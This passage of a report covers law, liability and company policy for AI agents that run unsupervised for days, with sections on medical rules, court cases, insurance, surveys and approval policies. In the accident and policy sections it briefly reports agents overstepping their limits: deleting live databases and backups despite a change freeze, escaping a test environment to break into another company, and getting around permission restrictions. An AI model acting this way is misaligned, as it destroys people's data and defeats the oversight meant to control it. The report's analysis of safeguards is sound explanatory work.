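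The test doesn't require a doctor to approve anything during a run. The developer can either keep a clinician who can check the software or treat the software as a device. A device may work without a clinician's interpretation, as an autonomous eye-screening device already does. For an agent that diagnoses by itself, the FDA therefore mainly requires evidence before the product goes on sale. But permission to sell a device doesn't by itself override state licensing laws, which may still allow only a doctor to write the resulting prescription.

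### Medical AI in the EU

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software that a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally a device of at least moderate risk, so an outside body must assess it before sale. AI in such a device is therefore a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the Article 14 oversight duties are due to apply to it from August 2028. National laws, not the AI Act, determine which acts only a doctor may perform.

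European rules are also lighter for administrative software. Software that only files forms or stores records is usually not a medical device. But if a public health insurer used an agent to decide who is eligible for care, the agent would be high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to significant decisions it made by itself. If those decisions were based on health data, the contract exception would not be enough, and the insurer would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

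### Two days of insurance requests

Most of these rules don't apply to the Sacramento hospital. SB 1120 regulates the insurer that answers a request, but the agent works for the hospital that sends it. The FDA's device rules don't cover the hospital's paperwork either, because the 2016 law also exempts software for billing, scheduling and similar administrative work. If the agent started suggesting diagnoses, that part of its work would have to meet the four conditions above.

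The table shows who would make each decision if the hospital and its insurers followed the rules carefully.

| Step | Who decides | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the insurer requires authorisation | The agent | None |
| Gathering records and filling in forms | The agent | None |
| Drafting letters and appeals | The agent | None |
| Certifying that the patient needs the treatment | The treating doctor | That request waits |
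| Adding or correcting a diagnosis | The treating doctor | That request waits |
| Ordering a different scan, drug or operation | The treating doctor | That request waits |
| Refusing a request as medically unnecessary | The insurer's clinician | The answer may come after the run |
| Booking an approved treatment | The agent, following clinical priorities | Usually none |

Booking can involve a medical decision. If two patients need the only free operating slot on Friday, choosing between them means judging who can safely wait. Doctors can set priorities in advance, and the agent can ask them about cases the priorities don't settle.

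As an illustration, suppose 50 of the 400 treatments turn out to need no authorisation, and 290 have a signed order and complete records. The other 60 each need a doctor to answer a question. In 25 of these, the diagnosis is missing or contradicts the notes. Another 20 need a signed letter, and in the remaining 15 the insurer wants the patient to try a cheaper treatment first. A cancer centre would probably have more questions for doctors than a clinic that mostly orders knee scans.

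An agent that handled one request at a time would stop 60 times, or once for every 48 minutes of work. If doctors took four hours to answer each question, the agent would wait 240 hours, and the two-day job would take 12 days.

It would be better for the agent to skim all 400 files first and send each of the hospital's 20 doctors a list of about three questions by Tuesday noon. It can work on the other 340 requests while it waits for answers, so it never has to stop completely. At five minutes per question, each doctor spends 15 minutes. If two doctors are on holiday, about six requests may still be open on Thursday morning, but the agent will have dealt with the rest.

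This result doesn't depend much on the assumed 15 percent. If 40 percent of the requests raised questions, each doctor would spend 40 minutes, and the other 240 requests would keep the agent busy until about lunchtime on Wednesday. It would have to stop only if too few doctors had answered by then. A hospital rule that doctors approve every submission would take more of their time, over 33 hours in total for 400 approvals at five minutes each. None of the laws described here requires those approvals.

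The hospital also has to wait for insurers to reply. A California insurer that receives a complete, non-urgent request on Tuesday can take until the following Tuesday to answer, so many refusals will arrive after the run is over. The agent can then draft the appeals and arrange calls between the treating doctors and the insurers' clinicians, but it can't take the doctors' place on those calls. Even if the hospital gave the agent full independence, it would still have to wait for someone at the insurer.

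SB 1120 doesn't cover a hospital agent's decision that a request is too weak to file, because the hospital isn't an insurer. Yet the patient can lose the treatment just as if an insurer had refused it. A sensible hospital would require human approval before the agent drops a request.

### Whether a clinician should always decide

Many clinicians and patient groups want to keep these decisions with a licensed person. Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association when SB 1120 passed, said in a statement on a California Senate website that AI has a place in health care but should never replace a trained physician's expertise and compassion. Another supporter of the bill warned on the same page that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's history and can lead to erroneous or biased decisions. Others stress accountability. According to Fox News, Julie Willoughby, who sponsored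 Arizona's law, said a refusal should come from someone with "the training and ethical duty to put patients first". The National Health Law Program, in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, worries that automation will leave people with refusals they can't easily challenge.

Wargotz (2026), in *Your doctor has to beg AI for permission to save your life*, argues that AI denials delay urgent care and leave treating doctors legally liable for the consequences. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the person blamed works outside the company that runs the software.

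The case against reserving decisions for clinicians is strongest where there are few of them. If a rural clinic's only doctor visits on Mondays, and requests to renew blood pressure prescriptions arrive evenly through the week, the average wait is three and a half days, and some patients will run out of tablets. A specialist's approval would be safer than an agent's decision, but many of these patients can't see a specialist, so their alternative to the agent may be no treatment. Utah has tested this approach in a pilot where AI renews some prescriptions.

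The two sides often argue about different decisions. A rule that only a clinician may refuse payment rarely withholds care, since software can usually still approve it, so the scarcity argument is weak against SB 1120. It is much stronger against a rule that a doctor must approve every routine renewal, but even there it depends on the agent correctly identifying which patients are not routine. Someone whose kidneys are failing may need a different drug, and if the agent misses this in a clinic without a doctor, nobody else is likely to notice.

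Doctors can already approve a whole class of actions in advance with a standing order. The doctor sets the conditions, and a nurse can then give flu vaccines, for example, without asking about each patient. If states allowed standing orders for software, a clinic's agent could renew ordinary prescriptions for days and hold only the unusual ones for a clinician to review. But standing orders generally authorise trained staff, so most states would probably have to change their laws first.

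## Liability: court rulings, statutes and insurance contracts

Liability law determines who pays if a decision causes harm, unlike medical licensing laws, which govern who may make the decision. It also applies to coding and accounts agents, which most oversight rules don't cover.

Suppose a furniture shop in San Diego leaves an agent in charge from Friday evening to Monday morning to answer customers, order stock and tidy the shop's database. On Monday the owner finds that the agent promised a customer a refund the shop doesn't offer, ordered 4,000 chairs instead of 400 and deleted most of the customer records. The shop broke no law by leaving the agent unsupervised, but it may have to pay for all three mistakes. Whether it leaves the agent unsupervised again the next weekend depends partly on how much of that cost it can pass on to the software vendor or an insurer.

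### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a machine's mistake also concerned a refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for just over C$1,600 and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

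In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

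In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it didn't take reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate and Moffatt reasonably relied on them. People often misdescribe the case as holding a company to its chatbot's promise as if it were a contract. Air Canada might have had a defence in its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy. A better-prepared company could fare better, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

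The tribunal didn't ask whether a person had approved the chatbot's answer. If a chatbot has 5,000 conversations a day, spending a minute approving each one would take 83 hours of staff time daily. Comparing its answers with the published policy before launch would probably have caught this error with much less staff time. The ruling gives the furniture shop a reason to test the agent's answers about refunds, but little reason to have someone supervise it all weekend.

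### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the federal claims go ahead in July 2024. Federal anti-discrimination law covers an employer's "agent", here a legal term for someone who carries out part of the employer's work. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The statutes don't distinguish between delegating to a person and delegating to software, and she thought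 that drawing this distinction could "gut" them.

She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The employers didn't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor isn't liable under the law either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

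Lin also contrasted software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" with software that takes part in the decision. An agent that spends a weekend researching candidates and choosing how to rank them fits the second description much better than a keyword filter does, so this reasoning probably exposes vendors of more autonomous agents to greater liability risk. The night-time rejections also mattered because they made it plausible that no person had made the decision. Delaying the emails until business hours would hide this evidence without changing who decided.

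At this stage of a lawsuit, the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim for age discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this is the first of two steps, and that courts scrutinize the second much more closely. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

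More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

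Workday's most important argument for oversight is that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the question job by job. If Lin agrees, these human decisions will have protected Workday, but they wouldn't protect the employers. Lawyers quoted by Sellers stress that employers remain responsible for the tools they use, and US law can hold an employer liable for a hiring method that unjustifiably excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it.

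### Agents that buy

American law accepted contracts made by machines long before anyone sold AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without review by an individual. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

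Under these statutes, a contract can be valid even if no person has read it, so a run doesn't have to stop for someone to approve each order to make it valid. The order for 4,000 chairs is probably binding even though everyone at the furniture shop was asleep.

The shop could still argue that it never authorised such a large order, so the order isn't attributable to it. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that a click on "buy" used to be good evidence of what a customer wanted, whereas an agent may act on broad instructions or preferences it has inferred. Contract law can also release someone from a mistake that the other side must have noticed, and a supplier that normally sells the shop 400 chairs might well have noticed. But the electronic-transactions act's rule on mistakes mostly protects a person who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's machine, and it doesn't clearly help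 a company whose own machine made the slip.

Courts have found it hard to attribute knowledge to software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), an exchange had cancelled cryptocurrency trades that software made at about 250 times the market price, treating them as an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, found no sign that he had meant to exploit such a mistake, and held the exchange liable for cancelling the trades. This approach suits a program with fixed rules, but the developer of an AI agent may not foresee that it will make a particular purchase.

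The law firm Cripps sees much the same position in Britain as under the American statutes. It regards an AI system as a tool of whoever deploys it, not as a legal agent, and expects the deployer to be bound by terms the system accepts, provided the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them.

The most important recent ruling on a buying agent concerns Perplexity's access to Amazon's website. Perplexity, an AI company, has an assistant in its Comet browser that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a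 person", so the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The protection from liability that this ruling seems to give vendors may be weakest for long runs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant worked through the customer's own computer, sending screenshots to Perplexity and receiving instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court left open whether a company would be liable if its servers did contact the site, or if its agent had more autonomy. An agent that shops for three days while the customer's laptop is closed has to run on someone else's servers, and it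 probably also has more autonomy.

Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now also sue the customers who use such agents. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It expressly declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as negligence.

### Agents that delete

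The two best-known cases of deleted data haven't produced a reported ruling. Fortune (2025) reported in July that a coding agent from the software company Replit had wiped a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, although he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one command also wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. A person on the loop would not have helped, because nobody can notice a deletion, understand it and stop it in nine seconds. An approval gate on deletions, denying the agent permission to delete anything, or keeping backups out of its reach would have worked.

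A lawsuit over such a deletion would have several possible defendants. PocketOS used the coding tool Cursor, which ran an Anthropic model and sent the command to the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's customers had bought nothing from the other three companies, so they would most naturally sue PocketOS.

Companies often settle disputes like this privately, especially if they want to keep working together, so the absence of court rulings doesn't mean that nobody paid.

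### Laws that stop companies from blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, has barred one version of Air Canada's argument since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut's narrower SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

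AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable. The person suing still has to prove a case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that someone else was partly at fault. If the San Diego shop's agent gives a customer dangerous advice about fixing a bookcase to a wall, the shop can't escape liability by saying that the agent made it up, but it can argue that it tested the agent, limited it to the manufacturer's instructions and had no reason to expect the error. The law therefore doesn't restrict unsupervised runs, but a company can't avoid liability for the harm they cause by saying that the agent acted on its own.

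### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU countries must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, that they put on the market after that date. A developer can't exclude this liability by contract.

People who suffer harm still have to show a defect, damage and a causal link, which could be very hard with an agent. For example, a family might leave an agent in charge of its heating for a week, and a burst pipe might flood the house. The fault could lie in any one of thousands of decisions, and only the developer would have the technical records. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

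Bauer points to another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The family would still have to show that a defect, or its link to the flood, was likely. The developer could then try to prove otherwise.

These rules give developers a strong reason to keep detailed logs of long runs, although the logs can also help the family's case. They give developers much less reason to add human approval. If a heating engineer had approved the agent's settings and missed the error, the developer would still owe the family full compensation, though it could try to recover some of the money from the engineer. Human review would help the developer only if it prevented the flood or made the product safe enough not to be defective.

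The directive doesn't cover most of the harm an agent could cause in office work. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use professionally. If the furniture shop were in Lisbon, it couldn't use the directive to recover the price of its surplus chairs or the value of its customer records. A job applicant also couldn't claim under it just because an agent had discriminated against them.

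A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases by making negligence claims easier to prove. Courts could have presumed that a company's failure to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions caused the system's output, if it was reasonably likely that the failure had influenced that output. That would have made records of human oversight more valuable. But the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor. Negligence claims over agents are therefore still governed by each country's own law.

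### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer can demand a human check that no law requires, and some already do. Criminals often email a company in a supplier's name and ask it to send future payments to a new bank account. Many policies that cover this kind of fraud pay out only if an employee first phoned the supplier, on a number already on file, to confirm the change. To keep the company covered, an accounts agent would have to wait for that call, but only before paying suppliers whose bank details have changed. If three out of 200 suppliers have changed theirs, the agent can pay the other 197 overnight.

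Insurers may also try to cancel a policy if a company misdescribed its controls when applying. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because, it said, the customer had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication, a login check that needs more than a password. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A company that states on its application that a manager approves all payments, and then lets an AI agent make them alone, could lose its cover in the same way. Companies may therefore keep an approval step they described to an insurer, even after the manager no longer thinks it is needed.

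Since 1 January 2026, insurers have had the option to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies by using standard exclusions from Verisk, which drafts much of the American industry's policy wording. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that companies may no longer have coverage they were counting on. It also cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. However, such lawsuits were rare in 2021, and many concern matters such as copyright rather than agents' mistakes.

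The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries, damage to physical property and harms such as defamation. Even without them, that insurance probably wouldn't have paid for the shop's surplus chairs or lost records. The exclusions would matter if the agent's advice led a customer to hang a bookcase badly and it fell on someone. For most office agents, coverage depends mainly on the company's cyber, crime and professional liability policies, which have their own wording.

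Other insurers sell cover for these gaps. In 2025 Armilla, a company that specialises in AI insurance, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines cover for agents with an audit against its own technical standard. Both depend heavily on testing the system, which needn't interrupt a run. But insurers rarely publish their full terms, so it is unclear how many agent policies also require a person to approve particular actions.

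The vendor is unlikely to cover much of the loss. According to American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the surplus chairs cost the shop $180,000 and the agent costs $1,000 a month, the vendor would owe at most $12,000, even if it was entirely at fault. The shop would bear the remaining 93 percent. The cap in a business customer's contract may therefore matter more to it than a court ruling about who is at fault.

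### What a sign-off is worth after an accident

If liability depends on negligence, a recorded approval should help the company, because it is evidence of care. None of the rulings above tests this. In Moffatt nobody claimed that a person had checked the answer, and in the Perplexity case the question was who had used Amazon's computers. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do.

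Once a court does examine an approval, its quality will probably matter, and the times in the log may show how carefully the employee reviewed what she approved. If she approved 300 orders in four minutes, she spent less than a second on each, and the log that the company kept to protect itself becomes evidence that she didn't read them.

A reviewer's sign-off can make the company's legal position worse, because some claims depend on what the company knew. If a recruiter noticed that a shortlist contained no women and approved it anyway, the employer will find it harder to deny knowing about the pattern. A cynical company might therefore prefer reviewers to see less, but the risk is also a reason to give them the time and authority to act on what they see.

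The clearest examples of courts blaming the person who signed involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Judges have since punished many other lawyers for similar mistakes. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and their signature certifies to the court that they made a reasonable inquiry, whereas an ordinary employee who clicks "approve" makes no such certification.

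If a shop assistant approved an AI agent's message to a customer, the shop generally still has to pay the customer, but it can discipline or dismiss the assistant. The assistant then becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

A sign-off shifts losses more effectively between companies. Workday's argument about recruiters would leave employers responsible for the rejections, and vendors can write a similar division of responsibility into their contracts. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, required customers to check output for accuracy before using it, with human review where appropriate. If the furniture shop skips a review that its vendor's terms require, the vendor has another reason to refuse to pay even the $12,000. This gives the shop a financial reason to keep people involved, although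 the review may benefit the vendor more than the shop's customers.

### How liability changes a long run

Liability depends much more on what an agent can do than on how long it works. The PocketOS agent caused a disaster in nine seconds, while an agent that only reads files could work for a month and do little damage except waste money. The furniture shop's most sensible response is therefore to narrow the agent's permissions. If chairs cost $50 each, the correct order would be $20,000 and the wrong one $200,000. A rule that the agent must ask before spending more than $25,000 would have stopped the wrong order while still letting the correct one through at midnight.

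When an agent repeats a small error, the loss grows until someone notices. If it wrongly refunds $50 to 20 customers an hour, the loss is $1,000 after an hour and $60,000 after a 60-hour weekend. An automatic alert when refunds exceed their usual level, or a daily limit on refunds, would prevent most of that loss without requiring anyone to approve ordinary refunds.

Some runs will still not be worth the risk. An unsupervised weekend might save a shop $2,000 in wages but carry a 0.5 percent chance of a $180,000 loss. The expected loss is $900, so the run saves money on average. A large retailer with hundreds of shops can accept that risk because its total savings will cover an occasional loss. The owner of a single shop may refuse it unless she can buy insurance, since one loss could close her business. A premium of $1,100 per weekend would still leave her $900 better off. If no insurer will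 cover her, she may keep coming in on Saturdays to approve the orders, even though no law requires it.

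## Company policies: surveys and case reports

A company's policy on overseeing agents may be unwritten, as when a shop owner comes in on Saturdays to approve her agent's orders. Larger companies write theirs down. Surveys are the main source on what these policies require and why, and case reports describe what people did during particular long jobs.

### How many steps builders allow

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were serving real users and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Most of their results cover 86 agents in regular use or in a pilot. The researchers came from three American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and collected the data between April and November 2025. Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies supported the work with gifts.

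Sixty people answered the survey question "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required?" about a deployed agent. Of these, 68 percent chose ten or fewer, and 47 percent chose four or fewer. An agent that takes one step a minute needs 4,320 steps to work for three days, so most of these agents seem to have needed user input long before then. But a step has no fixed length, and an agent could spend a whole night on one slow calculation. "User input" also includes more than approval, such as answering a question about what the user wants.

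The next question was what determined the number of steps. The possible answers were the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, preset limits and "don't know". Regulation, liability, security and cost were not options. If a bank's compliance department had insisted on a limit of five steps, an engineer there would probably have chosen "preset limits", so the answers can't show how often a rule was the cause.

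In the interviews, teams said they set limits because the problem was difficult, planning was unpredictable and responses had to be quick enough. Pan and colleagues also found that prototypes and research systems could take more steps than deployed agents. They think builders tighten the limits before launch to control cost and delay, and to stop one error from causing others. Legal caution would produce the same pattern, because most rules matter only once an agent has real users.

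The best evidence that reliability mattered more than law is how people with deployed agents ranked their challenges. Of 29 respondents, 11 put technical performance first, which included reliability. Five put compliance and user trust first, and one put transparency and governance first, which included deciding who is liable.

This ranking comes from a small sample, mostly of engineers, who deal with software failures every day but may never see the company's legal advice. The 86 agents would also exclude any that a legal department stopped before the pilot. The interviews do show some effect from existing requirements. In five of the 20 cases, fitting the agent into older systems with their own security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the company could use it.

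These answers are more than a year old, and agents have improved a lot since, so the answers are a better guide to why builders limited agents in 2025 than to how many steps companies allow today.

### What financial firms report

Finance has more rules than most industries, so if regulation limits agents, the effect should be easiest to find there. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supported the study, and partners such as the International Monetary Fund helped distribute the survey. Firms chose whether to take part, so those interested in AI are probably overrepresented. The sample also includes relatively many small firms.

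Reuters, covering the Financial Stability Board's June draft, reported that 52 percent of the firms were adopting agents, but this includes 29 percent that were only running pilots. The figure also doesn't show how long the agents worked or what they could do without approval.

When the centre asked what made it hard to adopt AI, 23 percent of firms chose the regulatory and legal environment. More chose a shortage of AI talent (41 percent) or problems with data (40 percent). The question covered AI in general, though, and a firm that finds AI easy to adopt may still have to approve everything an agent does.

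Loss of human oversight was among the main risks for 55 percent of firms and 42 percent of their regulators. If firms kept people involved only to satisfy regulators, the regulators' figure would probably be the higher one. However, the survey combined loss of oversight with "collective forgetting", in which staff lose the ability to do the work by hand. Some firms may therefore have chosen this answer because they were worried about a system failure, not about unapproved actions.

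Many firms seem unsure which rules apply to them. Of the 333 that answered a question on this, 65 percent said that both AI-specific and financial rules already applied to their use of AI. Yet 58 percent said they were not currently subject to any requirements on AI use, so at least 76 firms gave both answers. Some may have had different AI systems in mind, but others were probably confused. A manager at such a firm could sincerely say that regulation requires an approval gate without being able to name the regulation.

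Uncertainty about the rules can itself make firms cautious. In the same report, staff of the Bank for International Settlements describe workshops with supervisors and financial firms. Participants said that banks had little appetite for using generative AI or agents in high-stakes work and remained cautious partly because some supervisors hadn't issued detailed guidance. In the survey, 69 percent of firms wanted regulators to clarify their guidance on AI.

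Firms' stated concerns also do not reliably show what they do. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 42 percent of firms considered biased algorithms a top risk, but 65 percent of those that answered a separate question did not monitor their AI for bias. Similarly, a firm may report that a person checks every payment when that person approves payments without opening them.

Figures reported by the vendor Cognetryx bear more directly on whether agents need human approval. In the survey of financial institutions it describes, 7 percent kept a human in every decision, 55 percent gave agents limited autonomy under active human oversight, 33 percent let agents act alone within set limits, and 5 percent allowed high autonomy even for critical actions. Cognetryx calls the 55 percent group "human-in-the-loop", but active oversight could also mean only watching a dashboard. The share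 of institutions whose agents must stop for approval could therefore be anywhere from 7 percent to well over half. These are a vendor's second-hand figures, so they deserve less weight than the Cambridge results.

### Separating the reasons

A company's reason for having an approval gate determines what would lead it to remove the gate. The table shows builders' and financial firms' answers to different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

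| Reason | Evidence | What could remove the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The top challenge for 11 of 29 builders; 70 percent of financial firms worry about false or unreliable output | A better agent, or a better way to test its work |
| Security | 50 percent of financial firms worry about AI-driven cyber threats | Narrower access to systems |
| Regulation | The top challenge for 5 of 29 builders, in a category that includes user trust; a difficulty for 23 percent of financial firms | A change in the rules, or clearer guidance |
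| Liability | Part of the top challenge for 1 of 29 builders; 36 percent of financial firms worry about legal, contractual and intellectual property risk | Insurance, or a contract that moves the loss |
| Cost | One of the reasons Pan and colleagues give for tighter limits on deployed agents | Cheaper agents, or a spending cap |

Concern about reliability is the best-supported reason for human checks, and the one most likely to fade as agents improve. But a company can have several reasons for the same check. A bank might review an agent's payments because the agent makes mistakes, a criminal could trick it, and an examiner might ask about it. If the agent became perfectly accurate, the last two reasons would remain.

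Firms may also underestimate their liability. In the Cambridge survey, only 18 percent of firms thought the regulated financial institution should bear primary responsibility for harm caused by AI, compared with 38 percent of regulators. Firms more often wanted to decide case by case. A firm that expects its vendor to share the loss has less reason to pay for careful review. It may add approval gates after the first time it has to pay the whole loss itself.

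A survey could measure the effect of regulation more directly by asking companies which approvals they would drop if a particular rule were repealed. Their answers would still be guesses, so it would be better to compare similar teams in the same company, some working under the rule and some not.

### How an approval policy works

Suppose a concert ticket seller in Leeds wants an agent to move its booking records to a new database, a job that should take about four days. The company's policy sorts the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to undo.

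| Action | Rule | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and test data | Allowed | None |
| Writing and testing code on a copy of the system | Allowed | None |
| Buying computing time | Up to £300 a day, then the owner must approve | Stops if the agent reaches the limit |
| Emailing people outside the company | Standard messages allowed; others need approval | The message waits |
| Changing the live booking system | An engineer who didn't set the task must approve | The change waits |
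| Deleting live data or backups | The agent has no access | A person must do it |

If the agent stays within its budget and sends only standard emails, it can work until Thursday night without asking anyone. If it is ready to switch to the new database at 11 p.m., it waits ten hours for an engineer to arrive and approve the switch. The policy requires human approval for the most dangerous step but leaves nearly all of a four-day run unsupervised.

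The spending limit could interrupt the run more than the company intended. If the agent reaches £300 at two in the morning, it stops until the owner wakes up, even if nothing risky has happened. A limit for the whole job, with an alert when the agent has spent half of it, would control the cost without stopping work every night.

The owner is a named employee who is accountable for the agent and deals with its questions. Naming an owner doesn't interrupt a run, but the policy also needs a deputy, or a question could wait until the owner returns from holiday. The company logs every action, approval and refusal. If the log shows that engineers have approved 500 changes of one kind and refused none, the company has reason to ask whether the approval gate is unnecessary or nobody is reading the changes.

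Software has to enforce a policy like this, because an agent may ignore a written instruction. Six of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed gave agents read-only access, and three kept agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes can't affect the live system. One team put a layer of software between the agent and its production tools, so that the agent could use only the functions the team exposed. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but the agent could still get around the restrictions when different tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

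Some agents that served outside customers also had to get human approval at critical steps. The Financial Stability Board's draft gives the example of a financial transaction above a set threshold.

Public statements of policy are often much less precise. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a speaker who described the Bank of England's approach as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with "a human somewhere in the loop". An employee could meet that description by approving every action or by signing off only the finished report.

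GitHub, the code-hosting company, published more specific rules when it launched a coding agent in May 2025. A person had to approve the agent's work before a project's automated workflows would run on it, and the developer who had assigned the task couldn't give the final approval. The second rule prevents developers from approving their own requests without proper review, but it also means that every finished task needs a second person's time, which could become a serious limit for a company with many agents. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the trade body techUK, lists human oversight at scale among the problems that UK finance firms are still working on.

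### How accidents change policies

Companies also tighten their policies after accidents. The best-known accidents of 2025 and 2026 include the deletion of databases at Replit and PocketOS, and the OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Reuters reports that regulators have stepped up their warnings since Anthropic released Mythos, a model that experts think poses serious cybersecurity problems for banks.

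Some of these changes restrict the agent without adding an approval gate. After its agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It was also working on a mode in which the agent plans without changing anything. Requiring a person to approve every database command would have shortened runs, but separating the databases may allow longer ones, because an agent that can't reach live data can safely work longer on a copy.

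Public accounts probably exaggerate how much companies are tightening oversight. Companies have good reason to announce new safeguards after an embarrassing failure, but little reason to announce that they have stopped checking an agent's routine work.

### The Bun rewrite

Case reports show what supervision involves when a job lasts for days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's AI, Claude, to rewrite Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, in May 2026. Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had early access to a new model and an interest in showing it at its best.

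Sumner used about 50 workflows over the 11 days rather than leaving one agent to run the whole time. In these workflows, some copies of Claude wrote code, others looked for faults in it and others corrected them. No more than four workflows ran at once, so they lasted less than a day on average. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once. The work continued at night, and the agents saved 306 sets of changes between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 May.

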